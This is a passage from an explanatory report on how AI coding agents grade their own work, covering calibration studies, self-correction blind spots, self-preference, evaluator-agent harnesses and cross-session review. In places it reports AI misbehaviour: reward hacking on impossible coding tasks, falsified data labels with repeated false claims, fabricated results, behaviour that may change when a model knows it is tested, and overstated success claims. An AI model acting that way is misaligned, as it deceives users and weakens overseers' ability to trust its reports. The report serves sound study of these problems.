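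### Self-scores for rebuilt programs

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) mainly study whether agents can predict and control how long they work. In preliminary experiments, they also asked agents how well they had done on ProgramBench. In this benchmark, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to rewrite the program from scratch without internet access. Hidden tests score the result.

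The agents graded their work in the same session in which they did it, so they knew what they had built and tested. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to print a score from 0 to 100 before stopping. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 answered a separate question after finishing.

| Agent | Average real score | Self-score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | About 20 points too high on average |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.1% | About 20 points too high on average |
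| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | Usually too high, with scores in the mid-90s for several runs below 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.8% | Usually too low, typically by more than 10 points |

These scores measure partial success, so they aren't directly comparable with the probabilities in Kaddour and colleagues' study. If a program passes 80% of the hidden tests, the accurate self-score is 80, even if the program fails the task because every test must pass.

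The self-scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had little relation to their results on individual tasks. On php-src, a task based on the source code of the PHP programming language, two of the agents recognised that the work had gone badly and gave themselves about 70%, but their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

Opus 5's real scores averaged 96.8%, so it could have overrated itself by at most 3.2 points on average. It gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Opus 4.8's average self-score was about 85%, estimated from its real average and the size of its error. The apparent change from overconfidence in Opus 4.8 to underconfidence in Opus 5 may have come from similar self-scores while the quality of the work rose from well below that level to well above it.

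The same experiments show this clearly in predictions of time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both expected most tasks to take roughly an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so it appeared to predict well, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and was off by a factor of four. Neither could predict which tasks would take longer.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested self-scores on only one benchmark. They also asked the two older agents for a score in a different way from the way they asked the two newer ones, which could account for some of the difference between the two pairs.

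### Command-line tasks and work outside programming

Overconfidence also appears on command-line tasks such as configuring systems and processing data. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success from the task description alone, then let each attempt every task 32 times. On two benchmarks, the large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 and 15 points. The two small models were more overconfident, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

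On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, and Qwen failed every time. On another task, Qwen predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, but afterwards it graded 31 of them as successes.

Even an agent that is poor at telling its successes from its failures can benefit from grading itself when it makes many attempts. On the easier benchmark, a randomly chosen attempt by Qwen succeeded 42% of the time. When Qwen picked the attempt it rated highest out of 32 at each task, the success rate rose to 54%. When GLM-5.2 picked from the same attempts, the rate was 65%, and a perfect grader would have reached 85%.

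Outside programming, the error in self-grades depends heavily on the task. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) compares agents' reports with their actual results when they build statistical models. The reports were accurate in all but one of 72 runs on a prediction task, but too optimistic on a task that required generating data. One likely reason is that an agent can test predictions on data it has set aside, while the quality of generated data is harder to measure. The agents used different methods to check their work, so the comparison is only descriptive.

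Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their confidence after finishing each task. The tasks were research questions from the GAIA benchmark, which required web browsing and file handling, and customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Calibration and discrimination were modestly worse on the harder GAIA questions, although this varied between models.

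### Whether the error is shrinking

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved in recent models, with Claude models doing especially well. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

An agent's calibration can improve without the agent getting better at telling its successes from its failures. An agent that always predicts a 90% chance of success is overconfident by 55 percentage points if it succeeds 35% of the time. If a later version succeeds 85% of the time and still predicts 90% for every task, its overconfidence falls to 5 points, but its AUROC remains 0.5.

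The command-line results fit this explanation. On the easier benchmark, the three models' success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. Adding each model's overconfidence to its success rate gives average predictions of roughly 80% for Qwen3.5-9B, 77% for Tmax-9B and 86% for GLM-5.2. The predictions differed by at most about 9 points, while the success rates differed by as much as 31, so GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident mostly because it succeeded more often.

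The error can return on harder tasks. On the second benchmark, all three models lowered their predictions, but their actual success rates fell further, so overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points. An agent that seems well calibrated on simple booking pages may be too confident about a page with payments and several languages.

The size and direction of the error also vary by model. GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its rebuilt programs, while Opus 5 underrated its own. In the incomplete file reviews from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 59% to 96% of reports were misleading, depending on the model. A correction fitted to one model could make another's grades worse, so a company would have to refit it after changing models.

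A fairer comparison of model generations would give each model tasks on which it succeeds about half the time. Newer models would get harder tasks, so a higher success rate couldn't make them look better calibrated. The reviews by Cuadron and Gupta come close to this because half of the solutions were wrong by design. Even the newest models in those reviews could barely tell correct solutions from wrong ones, which suggests that models are still poor at detecting hard-to-see faults.

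### When the hidden tests are wrong

All these measurements assume that the hidden tests or answer keys are right. If an agent solves a task correctly but the answer key is wrong, its confidence is counted as overconfidence. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Almost every agent had better predictability on the corrected set than on the full set, and calibration improved most.

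Faulty tests are unlikely to explain the whole gap between self-grades and test results in Kaddour and colleagues' study. For GPT-5.2-Codex's average grade of 73% to be accurate, the tests would have had to reject 38 of every 73 correct patches, or just over half. For Gemini, the figure is about 71%. Fewer errors could still have inflated the gap, and random errors in either direction would have pulled AUROC towards 0.5.

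Models wrote the requests in Cuadron and Gupta's study from the projects' tests, so some tests could also have required details that the requests left out, like the file path in Anthropic's example. Two models together solved 78% of the requests in trial runs. The researchers then checked the rest for missing details and either rewrote them or kept them as difficult but fair. Models from three families also compared every request with its tests, which led to changes in about a quarter of the requests. No person has yet reviewed the final versions.

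When four models wrote tests from the requests alone, only 30% to 56% of their test suites accepted the original developers' correct code. The models may have misread the requests, or the requests may still have been ambiguous enough to allow several reasonable solutions. In the reviews, a solution counted as "correct" if it passed the hidden tests, so GPT-6 Astra may have been right to reject some "correct" solutions for faults that the tests didn't cover.

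None of these studies compared self-grades with results on phones, so the gap for phone users may be larger than the measured gap. In 71 of the 235 claims that overstated success in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, the agent said the software would handle a condition that it did not. One agent reported that a program would remove duplicate sessions from a list before displaying it. The agent had written code for this and the recorded tests had passed, but the claim was wrong.

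## Why a model misjudges its own work

An agent can give a broken booking page a high grade for several reasons. It may have misread the request and then written a test based on the same misreading. It may overlook a mistake in its earlier output, or favour work that resembles its own. Its training may also have rewarded it for claiming success. Each explanation has some evidence, but many of the experiments used short questions or summaries, which are much simpler than hours of work on a website.

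### The same misreading in the code and the test

Suppose the restaurant's agent assumes that every guest's phone uses the restaurant's time zone. It writes code that takes the booking date from the guest's device, then a test that books a table for Friday on its own machine and checks that the database records Friday. The test passes because the agent's machine uses the restaurant's time zone, and ten more tests with the same assumption would pass too. But a guest who books while travelling abroad could get a table on the wrong day.

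Mehta found that GPT-5 fixed no more bugs when it had to write a failing test first. That is some evidence for this explanation, though the longer runs may have cancelled out a real benefit.

In Cuadron and Gupta's study, nine of the ten reviewers of each wrong solution had not written it, yet even the best reviewer's tests rarely distinguished it from the correct one. So the weak tests can't all be due to one agent misreading a request. Either different models misread the requests in similar ways, or the faults were hard to find for some other reason.

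A cleaner experiment would have two equally capable models, one of which wrote the faulty code, write tests for that code from the original request. If the tests from the model that wrote the code caught fewer faults, the difference would measure the effect of misreading the request the same way in both the code and the tests.

### Mistakes that different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, with usually ten options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

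Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies. A second model from another company may therefore be a less independent grader than it seems.

A grader that makes the same mistakes as an agent will grade the agent too highly. Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a grader marks each answer by comparing it with its own. The grader gets the same 60 right, plus 10 of the other 40, so both are wrong on the remaining 30. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the grader accepts 18 wrong answers and gives the agent 78 instead of 60. If they agree on only a third, it accepts 10 and gives 70. A grader with the same answers as the agent on every question would give 100.

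Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to mark other models' answers. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two accurate models will agree on the right one and both be marked wrong. This would also make accurate models look especially similar. And a model grading software can read and run the code, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how often two models would overlook the same fault in a booking page.

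The same concern applies to safety testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 is its report on the model's abilities, behaviour and risks. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the models Anthropic used as evaluators came largely from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This is a weakness in the method, but it doesn't prove that the verdicts were wrong.

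### Errors in a model's own text

A conversation with a language model is divided into turns, each labeled as the user's or the model's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserted the same error into either kind of turn. A model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appeared in the user's turn, but stopped without correcting it when it appeared in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it.

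Tsui tested 14 models that answer without long reasoning, on problems ranging from trivial sums to mathematics with several steps. He compared how often each model still reached the right answer:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn but only 28% of errors in its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. Tsui tested Claude Sonnet 4 separately and found a blind spot of 41.4%.

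A lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the models could correct the same errors when the user appeared to have made them. The label and the position of the error changed together, so the experiment doesn't show that models recognise and protect their own writing, and Tsui claims only that the role in the conversation has an effect. A user's message also requires a reply, whereas a model whose turn already contains an answer can stop. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a tendency to stop without judging the answer.

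The 64.5% is also not the share of its own mistakes that a model overlooks. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had really made as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models had the knowledge to catch at least that share, but may have lacked it for the rest.

An agent writes code and comments on it in its own turns, but the harness returns the results of commands. The blind spot might therefore be larger when an agent rereads its plan than when it reads a failed test. The blind spot can't be the main cause of the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured, because their graders had not written the patches in their own sessions.

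### What reasoning models changed

Research by Huang and colleagues in 2023 made many people doubt that models could correct themselves. According to Tsui's summary, a model gives worse feedback on its own answers when it isn't told whether they are right. Those results predate today's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering and often change course partway through.

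Reasoning models had only a small blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some had a negative one, meaning that they recovered more often from errors in their own turn than from errors elsewhere. After an error in its own turn, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time with long reasoning turned off and 84.3% with it on. When Tsui left reasoning off but added the word "Wait" after the error, the figure was 86.8%, which shows that the model could correct the errors but usually didn't start to.

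Newer agents can therefore correct many errors that older models left alone. But GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model, was close to guessing as a reviewer in Cuadron and Gupta's study. Any model can see a wrong sum by rereading its answer, but nothing in the agent's text shows that a phone's keyboard is hiding the confirmation button. More reasoning would help with the button only if it led the agent to consider the keyboard or test on a phone.

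### Preference for one's own work

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) used written summaries to study self-preference, the tendency of models to rate their own output above other models'. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early tests of this kind did not separate self-preference from differences in quality. If a model's output is always better than its rival's, the model is right to prefer its own every time.

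Suppose one agent's booking pages work 90% of the time, another's work 50% of the time, and the first agent always recognises which pages work. When it compares one of its own pages with one of the other agent's, only its own works in 45% of pairs, only the other works in 5%, and both work or both fail in the remaining 50%. If it splits those equal pairs evenly, it will choose its own page 70% of the time without any bias.

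*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) separates legitimate from illegitimate self-preference by comparing a model's choices with those of independent judges. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 articles. A model's preference for its own summary counted as legitimate if the judges agreed and illegitimate if they preferred the other summary. Self-preference persisted when the model knew which summary was its own. Because the classification depends on the judges' accuracy, the researchers checked 283 of their decisions by hand.

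*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested whether models favor their own answers on tasks with objectively correct answers. Stronger models favored their own answers more, but much of that preference was justified because their answers were better. Models still sometimes chose their own wrong answer, particularly on problems they were bad at solving. They made this mistake less when they reasoned at length before judging.

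That last pattern need not be favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may accept any plausible wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Cuadron and Gupta compared each model's leniency towards its own wrong solutions with its leniency towards other models'. Their reviews suggest that some current models, including the GPT models, show self-preference, but not all do. Self-preference also can't explain why models in Kaddour and colleagues' study overrated each other's patches.

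### What training may reward

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward if its answer meets some target. If the target is a set of tests the model can see, code that passes them earns the reward even if it fails everywhere else. If people rate the final message, a confident "everything works" may score higher than a list of doubts. Either kind of reward could teach an agent to stop early and claim success.

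The most direct evidence about training concerns the training examples rather than the rewards. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in training datasets. In five common datasets for models without long reasoning, the typical answer contained no such words. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median answers contained 30 and 170.

Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. The blind spot shrank by 76%, even though many of the test problems were about mathematics and over 98% of the training examples were not. The model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself. This shows that training data can cause the blind spot or remove it. Tsui also claims that human raters contribute to it by preferring polished answers, but this remains a conjecture.

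Rewards can also improve self-correction. According to Tsui, reinforcement learning that checks the final answer encourages models to try different paths and back out of wrong ones. The effect probably depends on what the reward checks, because a reward for passing a narrow test gives the model no reason to look for mistakes the test doesn't catch.

Models sometimes use a trick to pass a test. *Reward Hacking*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview on coding problems that were impossible to solve. The model had the lowest rate of "hacks" in the comparison, but it still hacked 37.5% of the time in one condition and 20% in another. These rates don't show which part of training taught the model to do this.

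OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes misbehaviour in coding mainly to overeagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. This explanation is based on what OpenAI saw in the models' reasoning, not on an experiment. Astra misreported its work less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had changed the training at many stages, from the initial data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be traced to any one change.

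OpenAI also reports that as training went on, Astra's reasoning slightly more often mentioned how it would be graded or monitored, though this varied between datasets. This fits the idea that training teaches models to satisfy the grader, but a model whose reasoning mentions its grade can still report honestly.

Researchers could test the conjecture by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for passing visible tests and the other for passing hidden ones. They would then count how often each copy falsely reports success on new tasks.

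### Honest mistakes, unchecked claims and claims against the evidence

An agent can make a false claim because its check was sound but missed something, because it ran no check, or because it ignored a check's result. The table gives an example of each for a booking page that fails on phones.

| Kind of false claim | What the agent's record contains | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest misjudgement | A successful booking in an emulated phone, with no sign of a fault | "Booking works on phones" |
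| Claim without checking | No test at phone size | "Booking works on phones" |
| Claim the agent had grounds to disbelieve | A failed booking at phone size | "Booking works on phones" |

The same sentence appears in all three rows, so the user can't tell them apart without the agent's record. If the agent never ran a phone test but writes "I tested booking on a phone", the claim is false even if the page works, and the record contradicts it.

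Anthropic's system cards include examples that go beyond honest misjudgement. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes five cases in which the model fell short of human researchers. It labels two "Fabrication" and two others "Cheap verification skipped". Three also carry the label "Ignored correction". Anthropic picked these cases as examples, so they don't show how common each problem is. In testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

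A model may make a claim it has reason to disbelieve without trying to deceive anyone. In an experiment by Sethi and colleagues, telling the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering removed most of the false answers. Without that instruction, the model may simply not have used the evidence it had.

In tests reported in OpenAI's card for Astra, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found behaviour that is harder to explain as an oversight. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Astra sometimes repeated the false claims when questioned, or withheld corrections. It produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

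Apollo warns against drawing strong conclusions from Astra's low rate. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

Researchers often read a model's reasoning to decide whether the model knew a claim was false. This method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information.

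### False claims in OpenAI's system card

OpenAI measures misreporting with two tests. Coding Deception counts misleading statements in a model's final message after a coding task, including false reports of checks, completed actions, or work still running in the background. In Broken Search Tool, the model gets a question that normally needs a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test measures whether the model admits this in its final message.

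| Comparison | Coding Deception: rate of the older model relative to the newer | Broken Search Tool: rate of the older model relative to the newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 4 times | 10 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Nearly 8 times | Nearly 16 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna | More than 3 times | Nearly 3 times |

The ratios show a clear improvement within each pair, but not how often a user would see a false claim, since a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.1% are both fourfold. OpenAI chose coding tasks that tend to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception. Both choices make the rates unlike those in normal use. The last two rows come from slightly updated versions of the tests, so they don't show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra.

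For a more realistic comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn, while another model simulated their tool results. A monitoring model checked both versions for misbehaviour.

The monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Overstated confidence and false claims of success are typical of this level, but the totals also cover many other kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't measure how often the models falsely reported success. Flags for deception and for concealed uncertainty were less common with Astra. More serious flags were rare, at 0.063% for Astra and 0.135% for Sol.

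The monitor judged each model's reasoning and didn't run hidden tests on the finished work. It could miss an honest mistake, because the reasoning of an agent that wrongly concludes its booking page works would show no doubt. A model could do well on all of OpenAI's measures and still report that a page works when it fails on phones.

### Models that underrate themselves

The proposed causes all seem likely to make an agent grade its work too high, but Claude Opus 5 usually graded its rebuilt programs too low. Those low grades could be consistent with the proposed causes if an agent's grade depends on both the faults it knows about and how many others it expects to have missed.

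Let *k* be the points a program loses through faults the agent knows about, *m* the points it loses through faults the agent has missed, and *a* the points the agent deducts in case it has missed something. Then:

Self-score = 100 − *k* − *a*

Real score = 100 − *k* − *m*

Self-score − real score = *m* − *a*

Suppose an agent always deducts 12 points for possible faults. If the faults it missed are worth 30 points, it overrates its work by 18. If it does better work and the missed faults are worth only 3, it underrates the work by 9, even though it grades the same way.

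Shared misreadings and overlooked errors increase *m*, while self-preference or rewards for confidence could reduce *a*. All of these could affect Opus 5 without making it overrate itself, because its programs had so few faults. In one run, it gave itself 86% for a program that scored 99.5%, so the faults it missed can have lowered the score by at most half a percentage point.

Opus 5's low scores count against any theory in which training teaches every model to claim as much success as possible, because such a model would have given itself nearly 100. Training against overclaiming might have made Opus 5 more cautious, but that is also a conjecture. The agent may behave differently when it writes a report for a user, since it gave these scores in answer to a separate question after finishing the work.

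The correlated errors that Kim and colleagues measured can't explain the underrating either. The models they used as graders underrated stronger models by rejecting correct answers that differed from their own. A model that compared its work with its own answer would find that the two agreed, so it wouldn't underrate itself for this reason.

The formula assumes that the faults an agent deducts points for are real, but they may not be. Researchers could test this by planting different numbers of faults in finished programs and asking the agent to score each program. If its scores stayed near 86% however many faults there were, they would reflect a habit of giving that score. If they fell as the number of faults rose, the agent would be judging the work, even if its scores were too low on average.

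## Giving the grading to a separate evaluator agent

If an agent judges its own work poorly, a developer can have another agent judge it. Prithvi Rajasekaran's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) describes how Anthropic did this in its harness for long programming runs. Rajasekaran had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre, especially in design, where no test gives a clear pass or fail.

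### The planner, the generator and the evaluator

The system divides the work among three agents. The planner turns a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out detailed technical instructions because a mistake in them would carry into everything built from them. The generator writes the code one feature at a time, in rounds called sprints, and checks its own work at the end of each. The evaluator then uses Playwright to click through the running application as a user would, and also tests the server's responses and the database's contents.

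Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on a contract that defines "done". The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. They exchange files until they agree, and the generator writes code only after that. After the sprint, the evaluator tests the application against the contract and scores it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a detailed list of faults.

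The contract for a restaurant's booking page might require that a booking for four on Friday appear in the database with the right date. Because the contract is written before the code, the generator can't adjust the tests to suit what it built. But the generator drafts the contract, so if it misreads the request and the evaluator misreads it the same way, the mistake can still get into both the code and the tests.

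### A game maker and a music program

Rajasekaran first had the system build a program for making simple 2D games, with a level editor, a character editor and a mode for playing the result. A single agent received the same prompt for comparison. A later version of the system built a music production program that runs in the browser.

| Run | Model | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, single agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 |
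| Game maker, three agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 |
| Music program, three agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The single agent's game maker looked reasonable at first, but the games it made didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to input. The connection between the code that defined the characters and the code that ran the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where. In the three-agent version, Rajasekaran could move a character and play, although the character overlapped a platform after landing on it and a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

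The three-agent run cost 22 times as much and took 18 times as long, so its better result can't all be attributed to the evaluator. The planner had also expanded the prompt into 16 features over ten sprints, using Anthropic's written guidance on design. A fairer test would give the single agent the same specification and budget, or run the three-agent system with the evaluator switched off. Rajasekaran later removed parts of the system one at a time but reports impressions of the effect, not measurements. Rajasekaran both built the system and judged the comparisons, which used a few prompts and were not a controlled trial. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* quotes two outside practitioners who praise the design, but neither gives test results.

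The evaluator's reports show more directly what it contributed. In the game maker, the evaluator found that a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the drag began and ended. The delete key did nothing to a selected character, because the code required two selections and a click made only one. A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. Each report was specific enough for the generator to fix the fault without further investigation.

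For the music program, the evaluator checked the whole application after each of three rounds of building. It called the first version a strong app but found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and that it lacked on-screen instruments and graphical controls for effects. In the second round, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound, and that users couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging. The generator had tested its work before handing it over. The finished program could arrange and mix music, and Rajasekaran made a short piece with it entirely through prompts.

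The three checks of the music program cost $10.39 together, about 8% of the total, but the two rounds of rebuilding that followed cost another $42.77. A budget for an evaluator therefore has to include the repairs as well as the checks.

### What the evaluator missed

The evaluator at first excused real faults and tested superficially. To correct this, Rajasekaran spent several rounds reading its logs, looking for verdicts that a person would have disagreed with and rewriting its instructions. Separating the two roles did not remove the leniency, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

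Even after tuning, the evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and faults in deeply nested features that it had not explored thoroughly. It also couldn't judge the music, because Claude can't hear. It could confirm that a drum pattern was on the timeline, but not whether it sounded good.

An evaluator can also miss a fault because nobody asked it to test the relevant condition. Before the programming runs, Rajasekaran tested the idea on web page design with four published criteria:

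- Design quality covers whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
- Originality covers whether the page shows deliberate choices instead of templates and defaults.
- Craft covers technical basics such as spacing, contrast and the hierarchy of text.
- Functionality covers whether users can understand the page, find the main actions and complete their tasks.

None of the four criteria specifies a screen size or device speed, and neither do the four used for complete applications. An evaluator could make a booking in a desktop browser and give the page full marks for functionality without discovering that a phone's keyboard covers the button. Using a second agent to grade doesn't add missing conditions to the test, so someone still has to list the conditions in advance.

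In the design runs, the criteria also had an effect of their own. Rajasekaran gave the criteria to the generator as well as the evaluator, and even the first pages, made before the evaluator had given any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without them. That part of the improvement can't have come from separate grading. Higher scores also did not always mean better pages. Each run had 5 to 15 rounds, and Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle to the last one.

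### A grader with a written rubric

Anthropic has since added a simpler form of separate grading, called Outcomes, to its hosted service for running agents. The user writes a rubric, or list of criteria. A grader that can't see the agent's reasoning checks the agent's draft against each criterion and reports any failures to the agent. The agent then revises the draft and the grader checks it again, for up to three rounds by default and 20 at most, according to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*.

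Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents using the feature had a success rate up to 10 percentage points higher than with "a standard prompting loop", with the largest gains on difficult tasks. The improvement was 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. These are the company's internal results, and the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or explain what the standard loop included. The gain could have come from the rubric, the separate grader or the extra rounds of revision.

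In *Outcomes*, a guide to the feature, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) explain that the grader is a fresh copy of the model that did the work, with the same tools. They warn that its default failure is to approve everything. If the rubric only requires a report to cover a topic, the grader can find a paragraph on the topic and pass the report without opening any sources. They recommend making the grader produce evidence before it passes anything. For the booking page, that could mean showing the stored booking, not just confirming that the page has a form.

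Their example is a one-page report on the economics of charging stations for electric cars. The grader rejected the first draft because it gave no figure for one type of cost and took a company's loss figures from a news article. It rejected the second because the new source was a press release, even though the company had filed it with the US financial regulator. The third draft cited a full company filing, and the grader gave it a pass on all seven topics.

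That final verdict seems to have been wrong. The rubric required the company's most recent annual or quarterly report, but the accepted figure was for 2024 and the run took place in May 2026. Public companies in the United States report every quarter, so newer filings should have existed. The grader checked the type of document strictly but apparently overlooked its date. Nowicki and Bhat present the run as a success and don't mention this.

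### When an evaluator is worth its cost

An evaluator's value depends on how often the agent fails without one. With Opus 4.5, the applications were at the limit of what the generator could do alone, and the evaluator found important faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could reliably handle more of the work. Rajasekaran found that the evaluator had become unnecessary overhead for the parts the generator could handle alone, but still helped with the hardest parts.

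Other parts of a harness can become obsolete in the same way. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached the limit of the text it could hold. Developers regularly started fresh sessions to work around this. Opus 4.5 did not have the problem, so the restarts no longer served a purpose.

A simple calculation shows when an evaluator pays for itself. Let *q* be the chance that the agent's work has a serious fault, *d* the chance that the evaluator finds the fault and the agent repairs it, *L* the loss if the fault reaches users, and *C* the cost of checking and repair. Ignoring false alarms, the evaluator is worth using if:

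*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a broken booking page would cost a restaurant $600 in lost bookings, and an evaluator costs $10 a page and deals with 60% of serious faults. If the agent breaks 30% of such pages, the evaluator saves an average of 0.3 × 0.6 × $600, or $108 a page. If a better agent breaks only 1%, the saving is $3.60, less than the evaluator costs. An evaluator that tests only on a desktop deals with none of the faults that appear only on phones, so it saves nothing on them however often they occur.

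### A fresh session with the same model

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of some of the changes that Rajasekaran made together. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model finds more errors when it reviews work in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, then reviewed them with different amounts of the original conversation in view. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added models from other companies as reviewers. The reviewers had to list the errors they found but did not have to operate a running application.

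Precision is the share of reported errors that matched a planted one, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives averages over all usable reviews. Song calculated F1 for each review before averaging, so the rows don't follow the formula exactly.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
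|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same session | Full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Opus 4.6, same session, second review | Full history and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | Request and work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | Work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
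| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

Reviewing in a fresh session raised F1 by only 1.5 points over a single review in the same session, a difference that could easily be chance. But a fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the same session, which found fewer planted errors than the first and raised more false alarms. A second review is therefore probably better done in a new session.

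The first version of *Cross-Context Review* also claimed a significant advantage for the fresh session over a single same-session review. Song dropped the claim after checking the records. In one of the three same-session runs, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were the model's own output and excluded the run. With that run included, the advantage would have been significant. The fresh-session reviews were also inconsistent, with F1 scores of 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7% across three runs.

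The reviews also differed in language. The work and the same-session reviews were in Korean, but the fresh-session reviews were mostly in English. The scoring program matched keywords in the reviews against Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit. All the reviewers had low precision, partly because a real error that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm.

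### A different model

GPT-5.4 found 39.8% of the planted errors, compared with 27.1% for Opus 4.6 in a fresh session, but the difference in F1 was not significant. The two Gemini models, which also came from a different company than the model that wrote the work, scored about the same as Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 may therefore have scored higher because it is a more capable reviewer, rather than because it is a different model from the one that wrote the work.

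Different models found different errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 of the 150 planted errors between them (43%), while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%), a significant difference. But on the 29 pieces of work where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, almost as many as the 82 found by the mixed pair. The experiment can't separate the benefit of using two different models from the benefit of using a better reviewer.

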